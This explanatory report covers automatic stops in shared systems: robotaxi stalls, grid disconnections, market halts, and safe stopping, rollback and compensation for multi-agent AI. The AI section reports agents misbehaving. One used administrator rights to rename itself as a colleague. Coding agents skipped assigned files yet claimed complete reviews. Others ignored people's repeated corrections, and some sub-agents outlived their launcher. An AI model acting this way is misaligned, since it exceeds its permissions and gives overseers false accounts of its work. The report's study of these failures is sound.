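China reportedly responded by suspending new autonomous driving permits nationwide (S&P Global, *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*). Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, cites a Bloomberg report that companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. The suspension limited how many cars a future failure could affect, but did not change how existing cars stopped.

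### New rules and the Fourth of July

California adopted new rules four weeks after the Wuhan outage. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and companies then have two minutes to order their cars out. The rules set standards for remote assistants, require companies to report immobilized cars, and allow the department to limit the size of a fleet. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

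Three days later, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the traffic afterwards. Several ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them away. A car that one answer would have released can therefore need a tow truck if it waits long enough, much as a hovering drone eventually drains its battery.

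The cars also ran short of places to wait. KQED (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. An order to leave a zone within two minutes does little good if every road out is full.

San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote in a letter that the manual overrides for public safety staff had reportedly failed to work as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). He asked for working overrides and proof that robotaxis can handle large-scale incidents. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons learned. Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported a proposal for federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking first responders.

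Responsibility for preventing such stoppages is divided. When Waymo applied to carry passengers in more of California, San Diego's transit agency objected that Waymo's cars might block streets and trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the application in August. The commission's staff had asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, but they ruled that the transit agency's objection was not valid grounds for a protest and that safe driving on public roads was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles.

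### Better management or a better system?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout were an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars that needed help at once. He said they did not look like a software failure in the cars. He thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. He also wants companies to hold disaster drills with city officials, since an earthquake could stop far more cars.

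Waymo's timeline supports part of this criticism, as about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. In the invented example, a five-minute delay was enough to leave hundreds of cars standing still. But suspending service only prevents new trips. Cars already on the road must still reach a parking place, perhaps past more dark signals, so a suspension helps most if it comes before the queue has formed.

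Smith also sees a problem in the design. A company may need to free one car before others can move, which is difficult if its cars and assistants treat each car as independent rather than as part of one system. He suggests that the standard should set minimum requirements for the minimal risk condition, so that stopping is not always enough to qualify. He also wants companies, regulators and local officials to plan together for lost communications and overwhelmed assistants. He accepts that a city might keep robotaxis away from a large event for now, but not permanently, because people such as night-shift workers still have to travel.

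The two diagnoses are compatible, and Waymo's changes address both. The company now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should prompt it to act sooner. It has told the city that it is setting up a form of triage for operational problems. It can also notify cars that a region is blacked out. Jain told the March hearing that cars which receive this message need not contact an assistant at every dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

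At the same hearing, Waymo took full responsibility for the "communication gaps" that evening, but it disputes the need for new rules. In its filing, it told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the current rulemaking, because the cars had recognized dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. This argument addresses only part of the problem, since the congestion came from cars waiting for people to answer.

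The message to the whole fleet is the most direct remedy because it reduces the number of requests. But it also removes a human check from many crossings at once, so a mistaken message could affect every car that receives it. The message also needs a working radio link. If the Wuhan cars stopped because they lost theirs, headquarters could not have reached them, and they would have needed to pull over on their own.

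### Choosing stops for a whole fleet

Research on minimal risk conditions has mostly considered one car at a time. Kröger and Brettin themselves study privately used cars. They describe earlier work that judges stops by how often they occur, how risky the stopping place is and how quickly someone resolves them. These three quantities can be combined. If a fleet makes $f$ stops an hour, each lasting $T$ hours on average, and each standing car adds a risk $q$ per hour, the hourly risk is

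$$R = f\,T\,q.$$

Halving the average length of a stop therefore reduces risk as much as halving the number of stops. But the formula holds only if each stopped car adds the same risk regardless of the others. On a road with two lanes in each direction, an ambulance can get past one stopped car, but a second car stopped beside it blocks that side of the road. The second car might have stopped in the best place available to it and still have caused most of the harm.

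A fleet would therefore have to coordinate where its cars stop. Kröger and Brettin mention a proposal for "concerted" minimal risk manoeuvres, which several vehicles carry out together. They also describe work on restricted operating conditions, under which a damaged car may continue slowly instead of stopping immediately. A fleet could use this option to keep a lane clear by letting some cars continue to a better place while others stop.

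Tandon and colleagues also propose making cars understand gestures and spoken instructions from police officers and firefighters, which could free a car without a call to the company. But first responders would still have to deal with the cars one by one, which both Waymo and the city say responders already do too often. Tandon and colleagues recommend more remote guidance as well, which would add to the assistants' work during an outage unless cars asked for help less often.

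The cars also need to know their stopping places beforehand if they are to stop well without a radio link. Vielmetti and colleagues' vehicles do something similar, adopting a new plan only if it is compatible with their neighbours' stored plans. For robotaxis, each stored plan would have to end in a reserved space that no other car in the fleet planned to use. Parked cars and human drivers may occupy that space at any time, so the fleet would have to keep updating its reservations while the link still worked.

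## What do trading halts and power-grid disconnections show about automatic stops?

Grid operators and stock exchanges have far more experience than robotaxi companies with many automatic stops acting on one shared system. Solar panels, generators and data centres automatically disconnect from the grid when its voltage or frequency leaves the normal range. Exchanges use circuit breakers, automatic rules that slow or halt trading when prices cross a threshold.

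Designers of automatic stops must decide whether all participants stop at the same threshold or at different ones, and whether each stops completely or partly. They must also decide whether a stop covers one participant or the whole system, and whether activity resumes automatically or waits for a person to restart it. Power grids and exchanges have tried most of these options, and some went badly enough that regulators reversed them.

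### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

The European grid runs at 50 Hz when supply matches demand, and its frequency rises when there is a surplus. Rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required small generators in Germany, including rooftop solar panels, to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This made sense for a single unit, since switching off reduces the surplus. Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, notes that solar power was negligible in Germany at the time. By 2012 the country had about 31 GW of solar power, around 70% of it on the low-voltage network, where the rules applied.

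BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry, estimates that about 9 GW of solar power could have shut down at once on a sunny day. The European grid's reserve can cover a sudden loss of 3 GW. If a 2 GW surplus had pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz, the shutdown would have turned it into a 7 GW shortage, more than twice the reserve. Döring puts the worst case at 14 GW. The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006, before there was enough solar power for a shutdown to matter.

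A similar rule at 49.5 Hz would have disconnected wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 GW. This rule was worse, because a low frequency means that supply is already short, so even one disconnection worsens the shortage. A sudden loss of solar power at 50.2 Hz might also have triggered this second shutdown by pulling the frequency down to 49.5 Hz.

### Spreading or grading the response

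Germany's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie, 2012) required a retrofit of solar units. Where possible, a unit now stays connected when the grid frequency rises above 50.2 Hz and gradually reduces its output, by 40% for each additional hertz. Some older inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, can only switch on or off. Technicians set each of these to one of 16 cut-off frequencies between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz, spreading the affected capacity evenly over the range.

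The table shows how much output 9 GW of solar panels would remove if all of them followed the same method.

| Highest frequency reached | All switch off at 50.2 Hz | Cut-offs spread over 16 settings | Gradual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.2 Hz | 9 GW | 0 | 0 |
| 50.3 Hz | 9 GW | 1.1 GW | 0.4 GW |
| 50.5 Hz | 9 GW | 3.4 GW | 1.1 GW |
| 51.0 Hz | 9 GW | 9 GW | 2.9 GW |

If the cut-off frequencies are spread out, each group of units that disconnects reduces the power surplus, and the frequency stops rising once enough groups have disconnected. The units don't need to communicate because their different settings break the symmetry between them, as transponder addresses do in TCAS II.

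The repair was slow because the units were already on people's roofs. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a German forum for grid technology, counted about 315,000 units that needed new settings, most of which required a visit. It estimated that technicians could adjust 8,500 to 11,000 units a month and that the work on solar units would cost 65 to 175 million euros. The ordinance set a final deadline of December 2014, but pv magazine (2014) reported that the work was delayed because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part.

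The retrofit exempted units of 10 kW or less and those that would have needed a new inverter, so it reduced the number of units that switch off together, but not to zero. Gradual reduction has been mandatory for new solar inverters across Europe since 2018. Clean Energy Wire reports that it has helped to stabilise the frequency in some disturbances.

### Three voltage dips in sixteen seconds

Data centres caused the opposite problem in Virginia, where a large amount of demand disappeared at once. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reconstructs the event. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230 kV power line and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line, then tried to reconnect it three times from each end.

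Such attempts often succeed because many short circuits clear by themselves. This one was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The first attempts from the two ends coincided but the later ones did not, so there were six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for at most 66 milliseconds. The grid's protection worked correctly throughout.

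Data centres bridge such dips with batteries or flywheels, and many battery systems return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But some data centres also count the dips. Typically, three within a minute cause the whole site to move to backup power and stay there until someone switches it back by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. Altogether, demand fell by about 1,500 MW.

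The counting rule and the reconnection schedule were each reasonable, but the timing of the schedule triggered the rule. The initial fault and the first reconnection attempt caused two dips, and the second and third rounds each caused two more. If the rounds had been more than a minute apart, no minute would have contained three dips, and the counting rule would not have triggered. NERC advises grid operators configuring automatic reconnection to consider how customers will react. However, longer gaps would keep a line with a temporary fault out of service longer.

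The event did little harm. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz, and the voltage peaked at 7% above normal before operators brought it down. But NERC points out that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, not for the loss of so much demand.

PJM, the regional grid operator, reports a second loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026, its largest ever. In the July event, a fault on another 230 kV line caused data centres using 2,970 MW to disconnect. This raised the voltage, and data centres using another 1,099 MW then disconnected because it was too high. (The two figures add up to slightly more than PJM's total.) The second group was reacting to the first group's fallback, much as one drone's emergency braking can force those behind it to brake.

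PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said of the data centres, "we feel they are disconnecting too early". But a data centre has little reason to wait, because switching to backup power early protects its own servers, while the risk of too many sites doing so falls mainly on the grid.

### Rules against stopping too early

Regulators are responding with ride-through requirements, which specify how severe a disturbance equipment must tolerate without disconnecting. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards for large computing sites by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the proposed rules cover sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November, according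 to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

That first set does not include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027, so PJM has proposed its own. If FERC agrees, they will take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM (2026) says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event. PJM serves about 10 GW of such sites and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030, so a delay would leave more equipment to change later, as delay did in Germany.

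### When each stop makes the next one more likely

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power completely after high voltage caused generators to disconnect one after another. Many generators had been absorbing reactive power, which lowers the voltage around them. When one of these disconnected, the voltage rose further and other generators reached their own limits.

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence of events. At 12:32:57, the grid lost 355 MW of generation near Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 MW near Badajoz, and over the next two seconds it lost another 928 MW in several provinces. By 12:33:21 the main lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and the grid collapsed.

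The generators' thresholds were not all the same, yet this did not stop the chain. Spreading thresholds works only under certain conditions, which a simple calculation can show. Suppose groups of generators have thresholds spaced $s$ apart, and each group that disconnects moves the voltage by $k$. An outside disturbance raises the voltage by $x$. If the total rise is $y$, then about $y/s$ groups disconnect, so

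$$y = x + k\,\frac{y}{s}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad y = \frac{x}{1-k/s}.$$

Each disconnection in the German retrofit counteracts the rise in frequency that triggered it, so $k$ is negative and $y$ is smaller than $x$. In Spain $k$ was positive because each disconnection raised the voltage further. As an invented example, if thresholds are 1 kV apart and each disconnection adds 0.6 kV, an outside rise of 2 kV becomes a total rise of 5 kV. If each disconnection adds 1 kV or more, the formula no longer has a solution and the first disconnection triggers all the rest. A stop that worsens the condition that triggered it therefore needs a wide margin.

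Spain had almost no margin between the highest voltage its grid was allowed to reach and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, while the harmonised European limit is 420 kV. Generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some disconnected below the required level, and some reacted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. According to pv magazine, a significant number of renewable plants disconnected before the voltage reached the thresholds set for their connection points. Small rooftop solar panels also switched off, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

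As the frequency fell, a system-wide defence automatically cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. It worked as designed, but engineers had designed it for a power shortage, and the underlying problem was high voltage. Cutting off customers may even have raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines run at higher voltages.

The investigators attributed the collapse to several weaknesses, including protection settings, rather than to a single cause. Their simulations suggest that more equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented it. The investigators also recommend that grid operators check generators' protection settings and investigate unexpected disconnections in normal operation, before a larger disturbance exposes the same fault in many plants. These recommendations are voluntary.

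### Halting one security at a time

Stock exchanges use both local and system-wide stops. In the United States, the local rule, limit up-limit down, sets a band around a security's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses for at least five minutes. Under the system-wide rule, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. The same happens at 13%, and at 20% the market closes for the day.

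Share prices fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015. The local rule triggered repeatedly, but the fall was too small to trigger the system-wide rule. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts, citing a study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Markets Media cites an estimate that over 1,000 of that morning's halts, about 85% of the total, were in exchange-traded funds.

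These funds hold many securities but trade as a single share. Their prices normally stay close to the value of their holdings because traders buy a fund when it is too cheap and sell the underlying securities, or do the reverse. They can only do this if they have current prices for those securities and can trade them.

Suppose a fifth of a fund's holdings have stopped trading, and their true prices could be 10% above or below their last recorded prices. The fund's value is then uncertain by 2% in either direction, which is far more than traders usually earn from correcting a price. Many will stop trading the fund or demand a large discount to buy it. The fund's own price may then fall far enough to trigger a halt in its trading too.

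SEC chair Mary Jo White told an advisory committee that some funds traded well below the value of their holdings that morning. Each halt protected one security from a sudden price move but removed information that traders needed to price others. The exchanges also reopened securities in different ways, which the law firm Katten lists among the subjects of the SEC study.

Stopping the whole market avoids mixing current and outdated prices, but it also stops trading in securities that have no problem. Exchanges could instead link individual halts, pausing trading in a fund when too many of its holdings are halted. This would require a threshold, and a halt in one popular share would count toward the threshold for hundreds of funds.

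### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and if it moved by 7%, the market would close for the rest of the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

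The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so trigger it. Subrahmanyam (1994) set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. Traders who might soon be unable to sell have a reason to sell now, even at a poor price.

Suppose a trader expects to lose 3% if a halt delays a sale until the next day, but only 0.5% by selling now. Selling now is worthwhile once the chance of a halt exceeds one in six. As the price nears the level that triggers a halt, that chance rises for all traders at once, and their sales push the price closer to it. If the halt were a short pause that cost the trader only 0.3%, selling early would always cost more than waiting.

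By this reasoning, China's design was especially prone to the effect, because after the first pause a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market until the next day. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second halt, like the first, lasts only 15 minutes.

The Chinese case is weaker evidence than it looks, because traders had other reasons to sell. The currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The breaker may have sped up the falls on 4 and 7 January, but it did not create the pressure to sell. Share prices fell by roughly another tenth in the three weeks after the regulator withdrew the rule.

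Other studies have mixed results. *Trading Strategies during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (Goldstein and Kavajecz, 2004) examined 27 October 1997, when the New York Stock Exchange first used its market-wide breaker, and found signs that traders hurried to act before the halt. After the market reopened, it reached the second threshold in less than half an hour and closed early. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit triggered an auction lasting only a few minutes, so traders had little to fear from it. The difference fits the theory, but the studies cover different markets in different decades, so this is not a controlled comparison.

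### Do halts help?

Halts are hard to evaluate because they occur only in turbulent markets, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compared pauses in individual US shares with similar price movements that did not trigger a pause. Pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a price that reflected the available information. But afterwards, prices fluctuated more and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider.

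The best-known evidence for market-wide halts comes from March 2020, when the spread of Covid-19 caused the S&P 500 to fall 7% on four days. Trading stopped for 15 minutes each time, and the index did not reach the 13% fall that triggers a second halt on any of those days. A working group of market participants, including the exchanges that run the system, concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and had helped to calm the market. Four events are too few to show that the halts caused the recovery, but they do show that one market-wide halt need not lead straight to another.

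### Starting again

Restarting a system can cause as much trouble as stopping it. In Virginia, the grid's automatic switches caused five of the six voltage dips by repeatedly reconnecting a line that still had a fault. A person could have checked the line first, but relying on manual checks would make restoring power far slower after temporary faults, which are more common.

Because the data centres had to be reconnected manually, they stayed on backup power for hours after the disturbance was over, much as stalled robotaxis stand still until a remote assistant answers. But if sites using 1,500 MW all switched back in the same minute, the sudden demand would disturb the grid again, this time by lowering its frequency. NERC therefore recommends that operators agree with large customers on how fast those customers may reconnect. PJM has not yet developed such limits.

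Under Germany's ordinance, an inverter with its own cut-off frequency may reconnect only when the grid is back at or below that frequency, and only after at least 30 seconds. The delay keeps inverters from switching rapidly on and off. Because the cut-off frequencies differ, the inverters also tend to reconnect at different times. If they shared the same restart frequency and delay, they would all return together unless each raised its output slowly.

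After the Iberian blackout, engineers restored power by starting some power stations independently and building small separate grids around them, and by drawing power from France and Morocco. Several of the small grids failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia. Rooftop solar panels made restoration harder because they start feeding in power when their street is reconnected, whether or not the small grid can absorb it. Spain's transmission grid was fully back at about 4 am the next day. The investigators want clear rules for when small solar units may reconnect, and joint restoration exercises at least every three years for grid operators and the largest power producers.

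## What is a safe stop for an AI agent on which others depend?

Safety guarantees for drones, cars and aircraft require four things: a model of how each action changes the state, a known set of possible actions, a measurable definition of safety, and agents that follow the safety rule. These conditions rarely all hold for an AI agent that edits files, sends emails, makes payments or gives tasks to other agents. They can all hold in a narrow setting, as the spending limit example shows.

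| Condition | Drone with a safety filter | AI agent with general tools | Spending limit enforced by a payment gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of what actions do | Equations of motion | Partial, since a request may fail, take effect late or take effect twice | Each payment costs at most a known amount |
| Known set of actions | Acceleration within limits | No, and the set can grow during a task | Pay or don't pay |
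| Measurable safety | Distance between drones | Rarely | Total spending at or below the limit |
| Agents that keep the rule | Each meets its share | Uncertain | Not needed if every payment passes through the gateway |

### Which conditions hold

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as working in a state that is only partly observable. Many of the agent's actions also take effect in services that somebody else runs. Engineers can bound the errors in a drone's model, for example to within half a metre, but nobody has a comparable limit for what an email might lead its reader to do.

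It is also impossible to list everything a general-purpose agent might do, and the possibilities can grow during a task if the agent finds a new tool or connects to an outside service. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which sets out a framework for the Australian government on agents that work across organizations.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. Instead of looking Alex up, the agent used its administrator rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A person writing safety rules would be unlikely to think of forbidding this.

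Safety is also harder to measure. A program can check that a stored fact has not changed since an agent saved it, but this doesn't show that the fact was true. Designers also can't assume that an agent follows a rule just because its instructions include it. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they were asked to review. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files.

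Engineers can restore the conditions by limiting what an agent may do and enforcing the limit with separate software. If two agents may write only to their own folders, the operating system stops them from overwriting each other's files, much as drones that stay in separate cells cannot collide. This guarantees where the agents write, but not that the content is sensible. Reid and colleagues add that this approach restricts agents to narrower, more procedural tasks.

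### A budget that survives lost messages

Even a simple spending limit can fail when several agents share it. Zhu and Wang (2026) give an example in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. A user allows two payments, and a coordinator assigns one each to agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator concludes that A has failed and takes back its allowance, which B then uses to make another payment. Then A's original request goes through. The agents have made three payments on a budget of two, although each step looked reasonable.

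The remedy is to keep counting a payment until there is proof that it will not happen. Before sending a request, an agent reserves the most the payment could cost. The reservation becomes available again only if the payment service certifies that it has not made the payment and won't. A timeout alone never releases it. If agent $i$ has a budget $b_i$, has spent $s_i$, and has reserved $r_i$ for requests whose outcome is unknown, then

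$$s_i + r_i \le b_i \ \text{ for every agent}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_i (s_i + r_i)\ \le\ \sum_i b_i = B,$$

where $B$ is the total the user allowed.

Responsibility shares among drones add up in the same way, and each agent can also act on its own share without contacting the others. But the budget holds even if agents misbehave, because the gateway rejects any payment without a valid reservation.

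The proof assumes that every payment passes through the gateway, that records survive crashes and that agents cannot forge reservations. Zhu and Wang tested the method only on small formal models and two programs that they crashed deliberately, so it has no record in real use. The method can also tie up part of the group's budget permanently if the payment service never gives a definite answer. The limit covers only how much the agents spend, so they can still buy the wrong thing.

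### What a halted agent leaves behind

An AI agent may halt at a point where doing nothing causes harm, whereas a parked car can usually stay where it is. The agent may have paid a supplier but not yet placed the order. If it was editing a shared record, it may still hold a lock that keeps other agents from changing the record. The sub-agents it launched to do parts of its task may keep working with nothing to receive their results.

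The EU AI Act requires that people can halt a high-risk AI system "in a safe state". Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, notes that such requirements rarely specify what counts as a safe state. The standard for aircraft and drones suggests that the agent must be able to stay stopped indefinitely without harming those who depend on it. For an AI agent, this would mean leaving no half-finished transactions, held locks or unsupervised sub-agents, and making sure that other agents have been told not to wait for it.

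Requests in transit make a safe stop hard to verify. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tests agents with requests that time out but still take effect, some as much as two hours later. Someone who stops an agent just after a timeout can't tell from its records whether the requested action has happened or still will.

An agent that takes over the task faces the same uncertainty and may repeat the action. Wang and colleagues report that leading models did so in 56% to 74% of the benchmark's episodes in which a request was still in transit or reached the service twice. A unique key on each request helps if the service accepts keys and ignores repeats. Putting a key on every request that changes something cut the benchmark's duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. But *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) found in its experiments that suppressing duplicates did not reveal whether an action had taken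 place, so the replacement agent still has to check with the service.

### Shutting down sub-agents

Reid and colleagues recommend three controls for sub-agents that outlive the agent that launched them. An agent that shuts down should signal its sub-agents to shut down too. Every agent should have a limited lifespan, after which it stops by itself. The platform should cap how many sub-agents run at once, how often they send requests and how many resources they use.

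Suppose an agent launches three sub-agents, each of those launches three more, and each of those another three, making 40 agents in all. If one of the first three sub-agents has crashed when the shutdown signal arrives, the 12 agents below it never receive the signal. If each agent has a maximum lifespan of 30 minutes, those 12 still stop within half an hour. If the platform also limits each agent to ten requests a minute, they can send at most 3,600 requests in total before they stop.

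These controls end the agents' activity, but they don't complete or undo unfinished work. For example, an agent's lifespan can run out in the middle of a payment. If a platform starts many agents together with the same lifespan, they will also stop together, as Germany's solar panels would have done at 50.2 Hz. Staggered lifespans would avoid this.

The controls also apply only to agents that the organization runs itself. Once an agent has placed an order with another company, the organization cannot cancel the order alone. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest a cooling-off period before such deals become final. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for reversing an agent's effects, when necessary, to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs. If an agent affects several companies' systems, each company would have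 to reverse the effects in its own systems.

### Rollback and the domino effect

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state to undo what followed. This is fairly simple for one agent working on its own files. In a group, one agent's rollback can force others to roll back too, which the computer scientist Brian Randell called the domino effect in the 1970s. Suppose agents A, B and C save their states at different times:

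1. A fails at time 10 and returns to its save at 8. This undoes a message that it sent to B at 9.
2. B has acted on a message that, after A's rollback, A never sent. B returns to its save at 6, which undoes a message to C at 7.
3. C returns to its save at 5, which undoes a message to A at 5.5.
4. A's save at 8 still reflects that message, so A has to return to its save at 4.

By itself, A would have lost two units of work. With the domino effect, A loses six, B four and C five, for a total of 15.

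*Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that a language model restarted from the same save can produce different output. So after A restarts from save 8, B can rely on A's old message only if the system recorded it and makes A reuse it. If A were a program that always did the same thing in the same situation, it would send B the same message again, and B could keep its work without such a record.

Coordinated saves limit the damage by ensuring that no agent's save includes a message that is missing from the sender's save. In a method Chandy and Lamport published in 1985, an agent that saves its state sends a marker to the others. Each of them saves its own state when the first marker arrives, before it reads anything sent after the marker. If the three agents had saved jointly at time 8, all would have returned to that point and lost six units in total instead of 15. B and C would still have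 lost work because of A's failure.

AI agents also influence one another without sending messages, which makes it harder to tell which agents need to roll back. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents share a group chat and files. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents kept searching for four days, although people repeatedly told them the list didn't exist. Rolling back the agent that invented the list would have left the file and the other agents' memories in place.

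*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that if several agents' actions are interleaved, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

### Saves that already contain the error

A recent save helps only if it was made before the error. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of systems with several AI agents. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run, and its symptom appeared after a further 67% of the run. In a run of 100 steps, an error at step 18 would show at step 85. If the system saved every ten steps, the last seven saves before the symptom would already contain the error.

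In 35 of the 95 runs, restoring the agent's own state from just before the error would have been enough. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after a restore. An AI model made these judgements from the records of the runs, so they are estimates, and they cover only failed runs.

*AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that addresses the risk of repetition by restoring an agent's context and working environment together and giving the agent information from its earlier attempts. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed.

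### Compensating actions

Restoring a saved state cannot bring back a payment that has left the bank, but a refund may offset it. In 1987 the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into steps, each paired with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, a travel agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

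Several recent systems apply this to AI agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM (2025) has a language model work out the compensating actions when it builds the workflow. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions so that an "Undo Agent" can reverse them. It uses a single number for the severity of the problem to decide whether to keep or undo a group of actions. This gives it something close to the measurable definition of safety that drones have.

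*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles recovery instead of the language model. The software logs every use of a tool. After a failure, it tries again, then looks for an alternative, and if neither works, it undoes the completed steps. On customer-service tasks, both this system and SagaLLM succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 45% to 90% for a plain agent. Declining a task without leaving anything half done also counted as a success.

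A harder test required an agent to book flights for three people one at a time, with the third booking always failing. To succeed, the agent had to cancel the first two bookings.

| System | Successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successes with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Agent with instructions for recovery | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Robust Agent Compensation | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

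The test involved only two cancellations, so the failures show that compensation was unreliable even in a small case. But three attempts are too few to rank the systems, and newer models might do better. The comparison also depends on how well Perera and colleagues rebuilt SagaLLM, whose published code did not run properly for them.

Recovery can also become excessive. In a scheduling task where machines had permanently broken down, SagaLLM replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before abandoning the attempt. Perera and colleagues had removed its usual limits for this test, which suggests that recovery software needs limits as much as the agents do.

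Their own system has a different weakness. If it finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is reasonable for a tool that looks up the weather, but wrong for one that sends emails, because sending an email has an effect that can't be undone.

### Holding back what cannot be undone

The safest time to stop an irreversible action is before it happens. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's actions into transactions and treats each action according to whether it can be undone. The software lets the agent make a refundable booking immediately and cancels it if the transaction fails, but holds a confirmation email until everything else in the transaction has succeeded. Until then, the agent can still back out, as a drone group can while it holds a stored backup plan. *Cordon* (2026) similarly holds outside effects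 until it has validated the whole task.

In an email test, Atomix released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. In a customer-service test, where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, it completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. A simpler method that restored saved states completed 16, and the other methods completed at most 7% of tasks. Atomix recovered from faults about as well as the simpler method. Its advantage is in preventing irreversible actions, provided engineers have classified every tool correctly.

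Atomix also controls when agents that share a resource may finish. Each transaction $T$ gets a number $e(T)$, and each resource $r$, such as a hotel booking, has a counter called its frontier. The transaction can become final only when

$$\text{frontier}(r) \ge e(T) \quad\text{for every resource } r \text{ that } T \text{ reads or changes}.$$

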